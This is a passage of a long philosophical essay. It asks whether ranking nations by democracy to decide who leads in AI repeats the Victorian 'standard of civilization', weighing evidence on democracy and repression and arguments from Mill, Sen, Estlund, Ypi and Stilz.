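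Popper's method may also be too slow for AI, because it corrects errors that last longer than an electoral term, and it isn't clear that the important errors with AI will. An American president serves for four years, and in that time a government could gain a lead in AI, use it badly and lose it before voters could judge its record.

### Rights protection

The remaining argument concerns what governments build:

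1. AI makes tools of repression, such as mass surveillance, cheaper to run and harder to escape.
2. Where courts, a free press and rival parties protect rights, a government will find such tools harder to build. It will also find them less attractive, because its opponents may soon control them.
3. A government without those restraints has no such reason to hold back.
4. So the world will contain fewer lasting tools of repression if rights-bound governments lead in AI.

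Political scientists have long tested the claim about restraint by asking how far democracy reduces torture, political imprisonment and killing. In *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, Christian Davenport examined 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that democracy generally reduces both killing by the state and restrictions on political activity, but that moving towards democracy tends to increase both, especially restrictions.

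In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2005), Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues asked which parts of democracy reduce human rights abuse. They measured abuse on the Political Terror Scale, which runs from 1, where torture is rare and nobody is imprisoned for their views, to 5, where terror reaches the whole population. They measured institutions with Polity IV, a data set that grades states on criteria such as how openly they choose their leaders, how far other bodies constrain the executive and how freely parties compete. To separate the effects of institutions from what merely accompanies them, they compared each country's institutions with its level of abuse five years later, controlling for earlier abuse, population and war. Their main analysis covered 1,384 observations from 1976 to 2001.

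Neither a country's overall democracy score nor reaching 6 out of 10, the mark at which researchers commonly start to call a state a democracy, reliably predicted how much it would abuse people five years later. Only the top grades for elections, party competition and constraints on the executive, taken together, reliably predicted less abuse, with about a 3% probability that chance alone would produce so strong a result. The top grade for elections on its own went with more abuse. The states behind that result, mostly in Latin America, held elections but restricted parties or left the executive largely unchecked. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that under real competition there is little to gain from crushing a rival who may soon be able to crush you.

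This supports the argument but narrows it to full liberal democracies. A coalition that admitted every country with elections would include states for which these data give no reason to expect restraint. The political scientists advise some caution about the statistical significance of any single feature because the measures overlap heavily.

These studies also provide more evidence about violence than about surveillance. In a later book, Davenport reports that democracy reduces violence against the person more than restrictions on civil liberties, and that political conflict can overwhelm democracy's effect. The record is uneven even on torture. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights*, institutions designed to limit repression do not always prevent it and sometimes make it worse. Mass surveillance by AI is more like a restriction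 on liberty than like physical violence, so there is less evidence that democracy restrains one of the abuses Amodei most wants to rule out.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) study the technology more directly in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They collected 1,636 international deals for facial-recognition AI from 2008 to 2021 and compared this trade with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to separate demand for surveillance from demand for new technology in general. Relative to those other imports, autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI, and more likely to buy it from China. They bought more of it from China in years of political unrest, when their other institutions also tended to get worse. Beraja and colleagues found no such increase during unrest in mature democracies, where imports of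 Chinese surveillance AI were not associated with any decline in the quality of elections.

The simple counts look quite different:

| Average surveillance-AI deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much. They are usually richer and buy more technology generally, which is why Beraja and colleagues adjust for other trade, and a few heavy buyers probably pull up the average. The data come from company announcements and news reports, so they miss secret purchases. Still, the table counts against any claim that democracies don't buy these tools. The evidence does support the claim that democracies are less prone to buy them when people are protesting.

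### Four differences from civilizational rank

Even if all three arguments succeed, they still support ranking states and giving those at the top more say, as James Lorimer did with his three classes. A defender therefore has to explain how this ranking differs in kind from his.

One answer is that judging by regime type means judging governments and not the peoples who live under them. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese people themselves are "most likely to suffer" from AI-enabled repression by the Communist Party, and Anthropic wrote in May that it did not seek to undermine their interests or ingenuity. Carlyle could not have said anything similar, because he thought the defect lay in the people. Mill is a harder case, because he too wanted to free people from bad native rulers. But he thought they were not yet capable of governing themselves. Advocates of democratic leadership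 can say that Chinese citizens are as fit to vote as Canadians, and that the Party prevents them from doing so.

Sen's essay gives the best account of why this matters. Nineteenth-century theorists, he wrote, found it natural to discuss whether a country was "fit for democracy", and the British resisted Indian independence partly by questioning whether Indians could govern themselves. India did look unpromising in 1947, with an untried government, widespread communal violence and a partition it had not absorbed. Half a century later, Sen judged that its democracy had worked remarkably well. He concluded that the old question was wrong, because a country has to "become fit through democracy". Citizens who argue in public learn from one another and work out what they value and even what they need. This view conflicts with Mill's test, which required a people to qualify before it could vote.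 Someone who agrees with Sen will regard the absence of elections as a wrong that rulers commit against a people, and never as evidence of what that people can manage.

Distinguishing a government from its people is easier in an essay than in a policy. Export controls deny chips to Chinese hospitals as well as to the security police, and Anthropic's paper describes China's AI laboratories in general as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control".

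Defenders can also say that their test bears on how a state will use its power. We can learn a lot about whether someone will misuse a surveillance system from whether a court can make him switch it off, and nothing from his ancestry. Civilizational rankings included some relevant matters, such as published laws, but mixed them with irrelevant ones, such as marriage customs. Mill's claim that "barbarians" would not reciprocate also concerned conduct, but he merely asserted it. Scholars have tested whether regime type predicts conduct, and the results went partly against it, since elections alone turned out to do no good.

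The argument that regime type is relevant may, however, have implications its defenders don't want. If what matters is that a government is restrained from repression, elections are only one sign of that restraint. Amodei came close to conceding this in June 2026, when he wrote that the most powerful nations should be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". That standard would admit a monarchy with reliable protections and exclude an elected government without them.

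A state can change its regime but not its ancestry. According to the *Democracy Report 2026*, based on ratings of governments by Sweden's V-Dem Institute, 18 countries are democratizing, and 70% of autocracies that begin the process succeed. Plans for democratic coalitions, including Amodei's, build on this possibility of change. In *A League of Democracies*, the philosopher John Davenport proposes uniform entry standards and an associate membership for nations moving toward democracy. He expects the prospect of joining to encourage reform, as the prospect of EU membership has.

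This difference is decisive against Carlyle, but it does little to separate the claim from the lawyers' standard of civilization, which Japan met by changing its laws. It also offers more to states than to the people in them. A dictator's subjects cannot choose democracy the way a government can choose to sign a treaty. If Amodei is right that AI could make such regimes nearly impossible to overthrow, the people who most need democracy may lose almost any chance of reaching it. And if repression tends to rise during democratization, as Christian Davenport found, those who attempt it may suffer badly.

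Finally, democracies can fail the test they apply to others. V-Dem reports that democracy in the United States has fallen back to its 1965 level under President Trump, as he has rapidly concentrated powers in the presidency. It also counts 22 countries where the quality of elections was deteriorating in 2025, twice as many as in 2005. Amodei observes that safeguards against misuse of the military and intelligence services are already eroding in some democracies. Victorian writers seldom considered that Britain might lose its rank, although Lorimer thought that Russia could lose recognition if nihilists took over. A ranking is more credible when the people who drew it up can come out badly. But this matters in practice only if failing the test has consequences, and it is hard to see who could expel the United States from a coalition that depends on American chips.

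### From citizens to outsiders

All three arguments explain why a government's own citizens can risk giving it power. Applying them to people elsewhere takes a further step, which philosophers treat as a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists who should belong to the group that makes democratic decisions as its own topic, and an earlier edition explains that the usual argument for democracy from its results is that it produces better laws and better citizens.

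Suppose an engineer in Vietnam works for a company that must follow rules that an American-led coalition has written. She cannot vote in American elections, so the incentive Popper describes, to keep voters content, does not extend to her. Popper thought that election day should be a day of judgment, and that people who have lived through a government's time in office and "felt its repercussions" are at least somewhat qualified to judge it. But when a government acts abroad, many of the people who feel the repercussions have no vote.

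The protection of rights has the same limit. The Political Terror Scale measures how governments treat people in their own countries. Some of Amodei's proposed safeguards deliberately apply only at home. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons because nothing could justify using them against Americans, but he accepts a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries.

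Popper's argument for democracy is hard to use as a justification for deciding for others. He objected to dictators partly because even a benevolent one "would rob all others of their responsibility". If the engineer's country cannot realistically refuse a coalition's rules, she has rulers she cannot peacefully remove, however democratic the coalition is internally. Sen's argument creates a similar problem, because if people become fit to govern themselves by making decisions, having others decide for them does not make them fitter.

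To reach the engineer, the argument needs a premise that none of its domestic versions contains:

1. The citizens of a democracy can restrain their rulers.
2. *The same restraint protects people abroad who have no vote.*
3. So the rulers of a democracy are safe holders of power over people abroad.

Defenders of the added premise might argue that voters care about foreigners and punish cruelty to them, that officials carry habits of legality abroad, or that reporters who investigate domestic scandals also uncover foreign ones. These are factual claims that have to be checked against how democracies behave abroad, since their record at home won't settle the question. Even if the premise is true, it shows only that democracies would use the power safely, not that they have a right to decide for other nations.

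Many defenders need much less than this, and can make a comparison instead:

1. Someone will hold the most powerful AI, and the engineer will have no vote over whoever it is.
2. A government that its own people can remove is less likely to do her lasting harm than one that they cannot.
3. So she has a reason to prefer that a democracy hold it.

Elections may help correct a democracy's mistakes abroad even if its voters don't care about the foreigners affected. If American voters throw out a government over the price of groceries, policy towards Vietnam may well change too, because new governments tend to revisit what the old ones did. An autocrat's mistake abroad can last as long as he does. This is only a tendency, since changes of government also undo good policies and rival parties sometimes agree on a bad one. But because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, it is a stronger argument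 than the claim that democratic restraint extends to foreigners. The trade in surveillance tools gives some outsiders a more concrete reason to prefer a democratic leader. Beraja and colleagues found that China's sales lean towards autocracies and weak democracies, while American sales show no measurable lean either way.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane have defended a comparative claim of this kind about the use of force, subject to outside checks. On its own, the comparison justifies fairly little. It gives people abroad a reason to hope that one side stays ahead, and perhaps to accept that it withholds chips from a government likely to misuse them, but it does not entitle the less dangerous holder to write the rules for Vietnam. The comparison may also leave out options that people would prefer. The engineer might prefer Washington to Beijing but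 still rather have an international body in which her own country had a vote.

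## The case that ranking by democracy repeats ranking by civilization

Scholars of international relations compared democracy with the old standard of civilization years before anyone proposed a coalition to control AI. American foreign policy prompted much of this work. After invading Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush increasingly justified the war as a way to bring democracy to the Middle East, which reminded several scholars of the nineteenth century. In their view, powerful states were again setting a test that they themselves passed and treating the states that failed it as less than full members of international society, except that the top rank was now called "democratic" instead of "civilized."

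### Democracy as the new standard

Christopher Hobson compared ranking by democracy with ranking by civilization in *Democracy as civilisation* (2008). He argued that since the fall of the Berlin Wall, how democratic a state is has come to mark the limits of international society, leaving states that fall short "beyond the pale". He attributed much of this to the democratic peace thesis, which holds that established democracies rarely if ever fight wars against one another. Hobson called the thesis "Janus-faced" because it can also encourage war against states outside the peace. If democracies are peaceful because of their institutions, states with other institutions look dangerous "because of what they are (or are not)", as he put it, before they have done anything.

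Hobson also argued that a standard of this kind determines which states receive full rights and recognition, and that it is closely tied to the power of the states at the top. E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies* quotes the passage.

Hobson's *The Rise of Democracy* (2015) adds to the suspicion. It describes the wars that followed the French Revolution, when the other European powers feared that France would export popular rule. Lord Auckland, a British ambassador, wrote of "all the wretchedness and horrors of a wild democracy". Being a democracy then made a state a menace, whereas today "rogue regimes" are by definition undemocratic. In each period, the strongest states seem to have judged others by their own institutions. Monarchies feared popular rule, Victorian lawyers looked for ministries and law courts, and democracies now look for elections.

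This pattern would also appear if people had learned something from two centuries of experience, and Hobson doesn't deny that they have. He defends democracy himself, partly because it gives people room to complain and to press for change, and he asks its supporters to be humble. In *Beyond the End of History* (2009), he objected to treating democracy's present form as settled and its victory as natural, when for most of its past people had expected it to end in anarchy or despotism.

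### The same argument with one term replaced

Side by side, the two warrants look like this:

| | From civilization | From democracy |
|---|---|---|
| General premise | States that are civilized may settle certain matters for states that are not. | States that are democracies may settle certain matters for states that are not. |
| Particular premise | Britain is civilized and Oude is not. | The United States is a democracy and Vietnam is not. |
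| Conclusion | So Britain may settle certain matters for Oude. | So the United States may settle certain matters for Vietnam. |

Both arguments are valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. An argument that put "monarchies" or "states with a coastline" in the same place would be valid too, so the whole dispute is about the general premise. Mill supported his version by claiming that "barbarians" could not reciprocate and would benefit from foreign rule. Advocates of democratic leadership support theirs by appealing to accountability, error correction and the protection of rights.

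The "certain matters" also differ greatly between Oude and a coalition on AI. In Oude they were taxes, courts, land and the army. For the coalition they would be access to chips, safety rules and perhaps what a government may do to its own citizens with AI. Since nobody is proposing to annex Vietnam, a closer precedent than Oude is the middle of James Lorimer's scale, where Siam kept its king and its army but foreign consuls tried their own nationals on its soil.

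The coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026 even sorts countries into three tiers, as Lorimer's scale did: the founding democracies, the countries that qualify later and the repressive regimes outside. But Amodei puts a government in the bottom tier because of what it does, and it could leave by stopping, whereas Lorimer put most of Africa in his bottom class without asking what any particular government there had done.

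The argument from democracy has a gap that the argument from civilization did not. Ranking by democracy gives the United States no authority over Brazil, which is also a democracy. Yet Brazil buys its advanced chips from abroad, and the rules that Washington and a few allies write for the chip trade will bind Brazilian companies much as they bind companies in Vietnam, a one-party state. Something other than democracy has to explain why the United States writes these rules and Brazil does not, and the obvious candidate is that the United States has the chips.

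### Political right and material power

Christian Reus-Smit (2005) made a similar complaint about war in *Liberal hierarchy and the licence to use force*, arguing against fellow liberals, among them Buchanan and Keohane, who wanted to give democracies special rights in decisions about force. He began from the rules that states had slowly worked out through war and the end of colonialism. Under these rules, every recognised state, however weak, is legally equal, with a say in common affairs and the right to run its own. A state may use force only to defend itself or, together with others, to uphold peace when the United Nations Security Council authorises it.

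He charges that special rights for democracies would rejoin political right and material power, which liberalism set out to separate. A feudal lord judged his tenants because he held the land and commanded the armed men. Liberals answered that wealth and strength entitle nobody to a larger share of political rights, which is why a banker and a cleaner have one vote each. Sovereign equality applies the same idea to states. If any democracy could decide to use force without the Council, Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, would gain a right it could not exercise, while the United States could exercise that right almost anywhere. The rule would mention only democracy, but it would benefit the strongest democracy, which could then present its strength as a right.

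The charge applies to AI at least as well as to war. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply most of what a company needs to make and run advanced chips. If the claim to write the rules rests on elections, other democracies have just as good a claim, but they have no way to make others follow their rules.

Reus-Smit's opponents can answer that the equality he defends was never complete. Five states have a veto in the Security Council, and two of them, China and Russia, are autocracies. If strong states will have privileges anyway, it seems better to base the privileges on decent government. This objection has some force, but the veto is widely understood as a concession to power rather than a reward for virtue, so other states can resent it and bargain over it openly. A privilege based on merit is harder to challenge, because whoever objects seems to be defending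 dictators. *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* calls the Victorian term "refreshingly frank politically" for a related reason, since people who spoke of civilized and barbarous states at least admitted that they were ranking them.

A liberal might also say that equality between states is the wrong ideal, because ultimately only people matter and a dictator's vote at the United Nations represents his subjects only in name. That is a good reason to give his vote less weight, but it does not explain why the weight should pass to Washington rather than to his subjects.

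### The four differences against the record

Defenders of democratic leadership say four features distinguish it from ranking by civilization, but the older ranking had some version of each. They say that they judge governments rather than peoples, that their test bears on how a state will use power, that any state can pass it, and that democracies can fail it.

Victorians and their successors also distinguished bad governments from the people who suffered under them. Mill justified the annexation of Oude partly by the misery its princes caused. When British troops took Baghdad from the Ottoman Empire in March 1917, their commander, General Stanley Maude, proclaimed that they had not come "as conquerors or enemies, but as liberators". Iraqis rebelled against British rule in 1920, but British forces crushed the revolt, and Britain ran the country under a League of Nations mandate. Some of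 this sympathy for the subjects of despots was sincere, but it did little to restrain the British.

After removing the Ottomans, the British did not let Iraqis govern themselves, on the ground that they could not yet stand alone. Anyone who agrees with Sen that a country becomes fit through democracy cannot use that excuse. Ranking by democracy therefore still differs from ranking by civilization in one important respect, because it implies that outsiders owe a people an election rather than a guardian once its despot has gone. This difference protects people less while the despot remains, as the reach of export controls shows.

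The possibility of reform hardly distinguishes the two standards, as the example of Japan showed, but expectations of how long reform takes have changed. Linklater (2013) writes in *Civilizations and International Society* that when the League set up its mandates, most people thought the colonies in Africa, Asia and the Pacific would need decades or even centuries to reform. Advocates of democracy today usually expect a faster transition. Hobson doubts that they should, given that Europe took more than a century to reach something like stable democratic government.

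Timing matters more for AI than it did for consular courts. Japan spent about thirty years reforming its laws and was then admitted to a system much like the one it had set out to join. Countries may not have that long before powerful AI is built. Amodei has written that the critical period for building it will very likely fall within the next several years, which is the reason for denying China chips now. A country that began to democratize tomorrow would probably still be holding its first contested elections when the founding members finished writing the rules. It could join, but on terms it had no part in setting.

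The claim that regime type is *relevant* to how a state uses power is the most important of the four, and the Victorians made it too. A British merchant who faced trial in Shanghai had good reason to care whether the court followed published laws. Today's version relies on better evidence, but the best-known evidence, the democratic peace, is about pairs of democracies. It implies that the United States is unlikely to attack Canada, but nothing about how the United States will treat Vietnam, which is not a democracy.

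*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 article in *Current Affairs*, made this argument against Amodei. It mocked his picture of "the Good Democracies" that must stop "the Bad Autocracies", and argued that autocracy describes a country's internal life, whereas the danger of arming a state depends on whether it is aggressive. It judged the United States far more aggressive than China, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president.

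The magazine's comparison is too kind to China, whose government threatens to take Taiwan by force, and a state's past restraint may only reflect past weakness. A ruler who faces no press and no elections could also become aggressive with little warning, so regime type may still be worth knowing. But the magazine is right to ask how a state acts beyond its borders. It also raised the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack. If an alliance of democracies arms itself because it believes autocracies are dangerous by nature, the autocracies have a reason to arm in return, and the belief may help to make itself true. The magazine complained that Amodei, whose word "entente" recalls the alliances of 1914, did not discuss this possibility.

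So democracy's relevance to deciding for other nations distinguishes it from civilization only if democracies treat outsiders better. Scholars can check whether they do, and a defender of ranking by democracy has to accept what they find.

The remaining claim, that those who set the standard can also fail it, also has a precedent. In 1919 the Allies took all of Germany's colonies and justified this by Germany's "dereliction in the sphere of colonial civilisation". German troops had indeed killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people in South West Africa. The standard could therefore be applied to a European great power, but the Allies applied it to one that had just lost a war. Belgium, which was on the winning side, received a mandate over Ruanda-Urundi despite the atrocities in the Congo.

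Researchers have lowered their ratings of American democracy while the United States is at the height of its power. This is an improvement on ranking by civilization, but little has followed from it. *The Decoder's Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the American Department of Defense, and that its Claude model ran on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, a data-analysis company that immigration officers use to track down migrants. The article granted that none of this fundamentally contradicts Amodei's limits on domestic use, but said that his products could help strengthen autocracy at home. His June plan names nobody who would hold the United States to the coalition's safeguards, so for now the improvement makes little practical difference.

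### Is autocracy going the way of feudalism?

The resemblance to Mill seems closest in a few lines of Amodei's January 2026 essay, within his proposal for an international taboo against the worst uses of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for remedies like this one than for its warnings. Amodei added that a stronger position was possible. "Just as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution", he wrote, the age of AI could lead to the conclusion that democracy is the only viable form of government "if humanity is to have a good future".

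Theories of historical stages usually claim that societies move through a sequence of stages, that something such as technology drives this movement, and that societies existing at the same time can be at different stages. Mill needed the third claim to treat Indians as living in an earlier age than Englishmen. Amodei's comparison includes the first two claims but not the third. Powerful AI would reach everyone at roughly the same time, and he doesn't describe the Chinese people as behind.

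He also does not fit well into "liberal millenarianism", a type that Hobson takes from the legal scholar Susan Marks. Its best-known representative is Francis Fukuyama, the American political theorist who suggested in 1989 that liberal democracy might be the end point of humanity's ideological development.

| What liberal millenarians believe | Amodei in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| History has a direction and an end point | Partly: AI "could" lead to one conclusion about government |
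| The end point is liberal democracy | Yes, though he hopes AI will improve it |
| The West has essentially arrived and others have not | No: democracies rank second among the actors he fears |
| Democracy's future is bright | No: AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him |

The comparison between AI's effect on autocracy and industry's effect on feudalism doesn't work as a claim about causes. On the usual account, industry undermined feudalism by drawing labour off the land and enriching people who were not lords. Amodei fears that AI will instead make autocracy work better than ever. The history doesn't fit the comparison well either. Serfdom had faded in England long before the factories came, and Russia, which freed its serfs in 1861, industrialised under the tsars and then under the Communist Party. Industrial societies have been democratic, fascist and communist, so if AI resembles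 industry, it will probably be compatible with several kinds of regime.

Ranking nations by democracy also conflicts with the argument that democracy is valuable because it lets people correct errors. Popper, the main source of that argument, criticized Marx and others at length for claiming to know where history was heading. Someone who supports democracy because nobody knows the right answers cannot consistently claim that democracy is the final answer.

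Amodei's stronger position, that AI could make autocracy no longer viable, makes more sense as a moral judgement, and the word "viable" is misleading. Autocracy would become unacceptable because AI had made it too hard to escape. Mill thought despotism right for some peoples at some times, whereas this position would rule it out for every people from a certain date, much as states came to rule out slavery. It treats peoples more equally than Mill did, but it is harsher on governments. The Sultan of Brunei, who threatens nobody, would fail the test for being a sultan. Hobson worried about cases like this, in which others count a ruler as a danger because of what he is. Amodei did not commit himself to the stronger position, and the looser wording of his June plan could leave room for a sultan who adopted the right protections.

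### What a shared form proves

A sound argument and an absurd one can have the same form. "Anyone with a certain quality may operate on patients, and she has it, so she may operate" is a good argument if the quality is a surgeon's training and a terrible one if it is noble birth. Pointing out that "democratic" now stands where "civilized" once stood therefore shows little about whether the new argument is sound. The useful questions are whether the states ranked highest really are democratic, and whether being democratic is relevant to deciding for others.

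The history is still relevant. Mill was clever, opposed the racial doctrines of his day, and sincerely wanted Indians to benefit from British rule, but he mistook his own country's position in the world for a fact about human progress. An argument that one's own country should be in charge therefore needs more evidence than most, and it is reasonable to ask this of people in San Francisco as well as in Victorian London.

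The old standard was also right about some things. In *Human Rights*, Jack Donnelly (1998) tried to answer scepticism about international human rights by arguing that they had become very much like a new standard of civilization. He meant this as a point in their favour. Colonial powers had abused the old standard, but he wanted to keep its underlying idea that a government's full standing among other governments should depend partly on how decently it behaves.

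The campaign against the slave trade is a good example of what he wanted to keep. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil banned the trade within months. Britain was deciding for another country in the name of civilization, and hardly anyone now regrets it. But Lorimer later placed Brazil, like the other independent states of the Americas, in his top class. Britain objected to a practice, and Brazil's rank did not prevent the intervention.

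Human rights work in the same way. They bind the highest-ranked state as well as the lowest, and a state that respects them does not gain the right to judge others. They also include elections, since the Universal Declaration of 1948 bases a government's authority on the will of the people, expressed in genuine elections. Forty-eight states voted for the Declaration and none against, though eight abstained and most of Africa, still under colonial rule, had no vote. Hobson recounts that governments went further at a United Nations summit in 2005 and called democracy "a universal value", though the organisation's Charter does not mention democracy. Many of those governments were autocracies, and he notes that most autocracies say they are already democratic or on the way, so signing committed them to little. Even so, their signatures make it difficult to dismiss elections as a Western custom,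 like the marriage laws that Victorian lawyers held against the Ottomans.

Two differences between ranking by democracy and ranking by civilization therefore remain. Advocates of democratic leadership believe that the people under the lowest-ranked governments could govern themselves now, and they rank states by a quality whose effects abroad researchers can measure. If the measurements favour democracies, outsiders would have a reason to trust them with more power than other states. But the belief about self-government weakens the case for deciding for other nations, because the better a people can govern itself, the less reason anyone has to settle its affairs without asking it.

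## The case that no ranking gives a right to decide for others

Some philosophers would deny that democracies may decide for other nations even if research showed that democracies treat outsiders well. Most of the international law that states have made since 1945 supports their view. They think Mill would have been wrong even with a better scale than civilization, because an accurate ranking would show only which nations govern well, and governing better does not give a nation authority over others.

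### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the American philosopher David Estlund made this argument about the citizens of a single state. He defines authority as the moral power to put people under a duty by commanding them, and legitimacy as the moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. A government with a large army may lack both authority and legitimacy.

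Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what should be done. But he denies that knowing better gives them the right to rule, and calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, and for Estlund a ruler's expertise does not make up for that.

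The inference from a ranking to a right to decide needs a further principle, and the obvious one, that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws, is implausible. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund noted that under this principle Catholics would have a right to govern everyone else if Catholicism were true. If they were powerful enough, only Catholics would need to judge whether it was. Caplan had wanted to give economists more say. Estlund thought the argument was no better with economists in place of Catholics, and it is no better with democracies.

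Caplan answered, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He has a point, since size gives a majority no more right to rule than knowledge gives experts. But Estlund rests democracy on its procedure, not on numbers. He argues that if only fairness mattered, we could flip a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds even when it is wrong, because the procedure tends to get things right and is acceptable to people with very different outlooks.

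That last condition decides whether a claim to rule succeeds. A justification has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones, but it need not satisfy people who are crazy or vicious. An objection based on the belief that one's own race should rule others has no moral weight. Caplan thought this came close to a circular defense of democracy, and a lot does depend on who decides which objections are reasonable.

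Estlund was not writing about relations between states, but his test sorts the rankings fairly well. Carlyle's claim that some people are born lords of others fails at once. Mill's claim fails because a reasonable Bengali could reject his view of who was "barbarian". A dictator's objection to democratic leadership may carry no weight if he only wants to keep his subjects under him. But even a scrupulous jury in Ohio has no power to settle a lawsuit in Hanoi, and the engineer in Vietnam can likewise believe democracies are better governed than her country and still reasonably deny that Washington may write her company's rules.

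Defenders of democratic leadership have a better reply, which the philosopher Jason Brennan made in defense of rule by the well-informed and which *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes with approval. Brennan agrees that competence alone does not entitle a person to power over others, but he thinks incompetence can be a reason to deny someone such power. His reply therefore gives much stronger support for withholding chips from a government that would abuse them than for setting terms for other nations.

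### Colonial rule without the cruelty

If cruelty were the only thing wrong with empires, a kind empire would be acceptable, and perhaps a kind coalition would be too. Several philosophers have therefore asked whether colonial rule would be wrong even if the rulers behaved well.

The political theorist Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* that good rules do not make up for having imposed them. In her view, colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms, whether in how the rules are made, in what they contain, or in both. She compares this to a forced marriage. Your parents have married you to a drunk who rules the household harshly, and they now propose to end that marriage and force you into another, with a richer and kinder man. He would be a better husband, but you would again have no say in whom you marry.

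Ypi follows the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that anyone may propose dealings with foreigners, but who thought China and Japan were wise to restrict European traders after seeing how they behaved. She thinks it can be wrong to refuse a fair offer. But an offer that one side can enforce is more like a threat. A signature may not be enough to make an agreement fair either, since some peoples signed treaties with Europeans after coming to depend on goods that Europeans had brought, such as alcohol, or guns, which led neighbouring tribes to race to arm themselves. A government that joins a chip coalition mainly because its neighbour has joined is in a similar position, although the coalition would at least state its terms openly. Ypi adds that present-day trade relations can be colonial in the same sense if they deny one side an equal voice.

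Laura Valentini replies in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* that the wrong Ypi describes does not exist. She imagines that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada, governs it justly and gives Canadians the same votes and rights as Swedes. She then asks whose consent was missing, if the takeover is wrong because nobody asked the Canadians.

1. It might be the consent of each individual. But a policeman may stop an attacker without the attacker's consent, and Swedish anarchists have never consented to Sweden. By this standard every government on earth is colonial.
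2. It might be the consent of Canada as a collective body. But then the consent of a tyrannical state would count too, even if its subjects would welcome a takeover and only its officials objected.

Valentini holds that individual people are what ultimately matters, and that a state has moral standing only so far as it serves their legitimate interests. On this view, a takeover can wrong a people as a collective only if their state was already reasonably just. She doubts that many colonized societies, or their colonizers, met that condition. She still considers colonialism abhorrent because of its racism, violence and exploitation, and because it gave colonized people an inferior status.

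Of these philosophers, Valentini would appeal most to an advocate of ranking by democracy, because she makes a state's claim to be left alone depend on how it treats people. But her account gives a democratic coalition less support than this suggests. In her example, the Canadians get votes in Sweden. Nobody proposes to give Vietnamese citizens votes in American elections, so a coalition that wrote rules for Vietnam would create the unequal status she condemns. Making rules from a distance is therefore harder to defend than a benevolent takeover that leaves everyone equal.

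In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), Anna Stilz imagines that France overthrew the Libyan dictator Muammar Qaddafi in 2011, annexed the country, governed it justly and gave every Libyan full French citizenship. Libyans would have had real votes and better protection for their rights. Stilz believes they would still have had a claim to their own state, so the denial of rights and votes can't fully explain what was wrong with colonial rule. Real cases support her view. Ireland elected members to the British parliament for more than a century, and France gave Algerians the vote in the 1950s, but both peoples still wanted independence.

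She explains this by saying that people have two kinds of interest in their institutions. As "takers" they need protection and services, and as "makers" they want to be able to see the institutions as something they and their fellow citizens built and keep going. A foreign government can satisfy the first interest and still frustrate the second. The claim can lapse, as she thinks it did in Hawaii, which the United States annexed in 1898 and whose voters overwhelmingly backed statehood in the 1950s.

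| | A democracy annexes another decent state and governs it well | A democracy annexes a tyranny and governs it well | What is wrong with colonial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ypi | Wrong | Wrong, even if the people end up better off | It imposes an association without the other side's agreement |
| Valentini | Perhaps wrong, since the state was already reasonably just | Not wrong merely for lack of the state's consent | Racism, violence, exploitation and unequal status |
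| Stilz | Wrong if the people value their own state | Wrong if the people want their own state and could run it decently | It denies people institutions they can regard as their own |

Stilz makes one large exception. People can genuinely support their institutions only if they are safe and free to speak, so she thinks foreign rule might be legitimate for a time where a people could not yet maintain even those conditions. This sounds uncomfortably like the mandates, but she denies that a colonizer may judge whether its own subjects are ready. Ideally, an impartial international body would make that judgement and run the temporary government. By that standard, no coalition of democracies could appoint itself, because it would be neither impartial nor international enough.

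Stilz criticizes Allen Buchanan for caring only about how well a state protects rights. Buchanan and Ritwik Agrawal have since argued that the fundamental wrong of colonialism is that it denies autonomy to the colonized. *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026) objects that Ypi and Stilz were asking whether colonialism is wrong as such, not which of its wrongs is most fundamental.

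### What states have agreed

Governments adopted a blunter version of the principle in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960). It recognizes that all peoples have a right to self-determination and says that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Even if some countries are better prepared than others, this leaves no room for Mill's test of readiness or, strictly, for Stilz's exception. Eighty-nine states voted in favour and none against, but nine abstained, including Britain, France and the United States.

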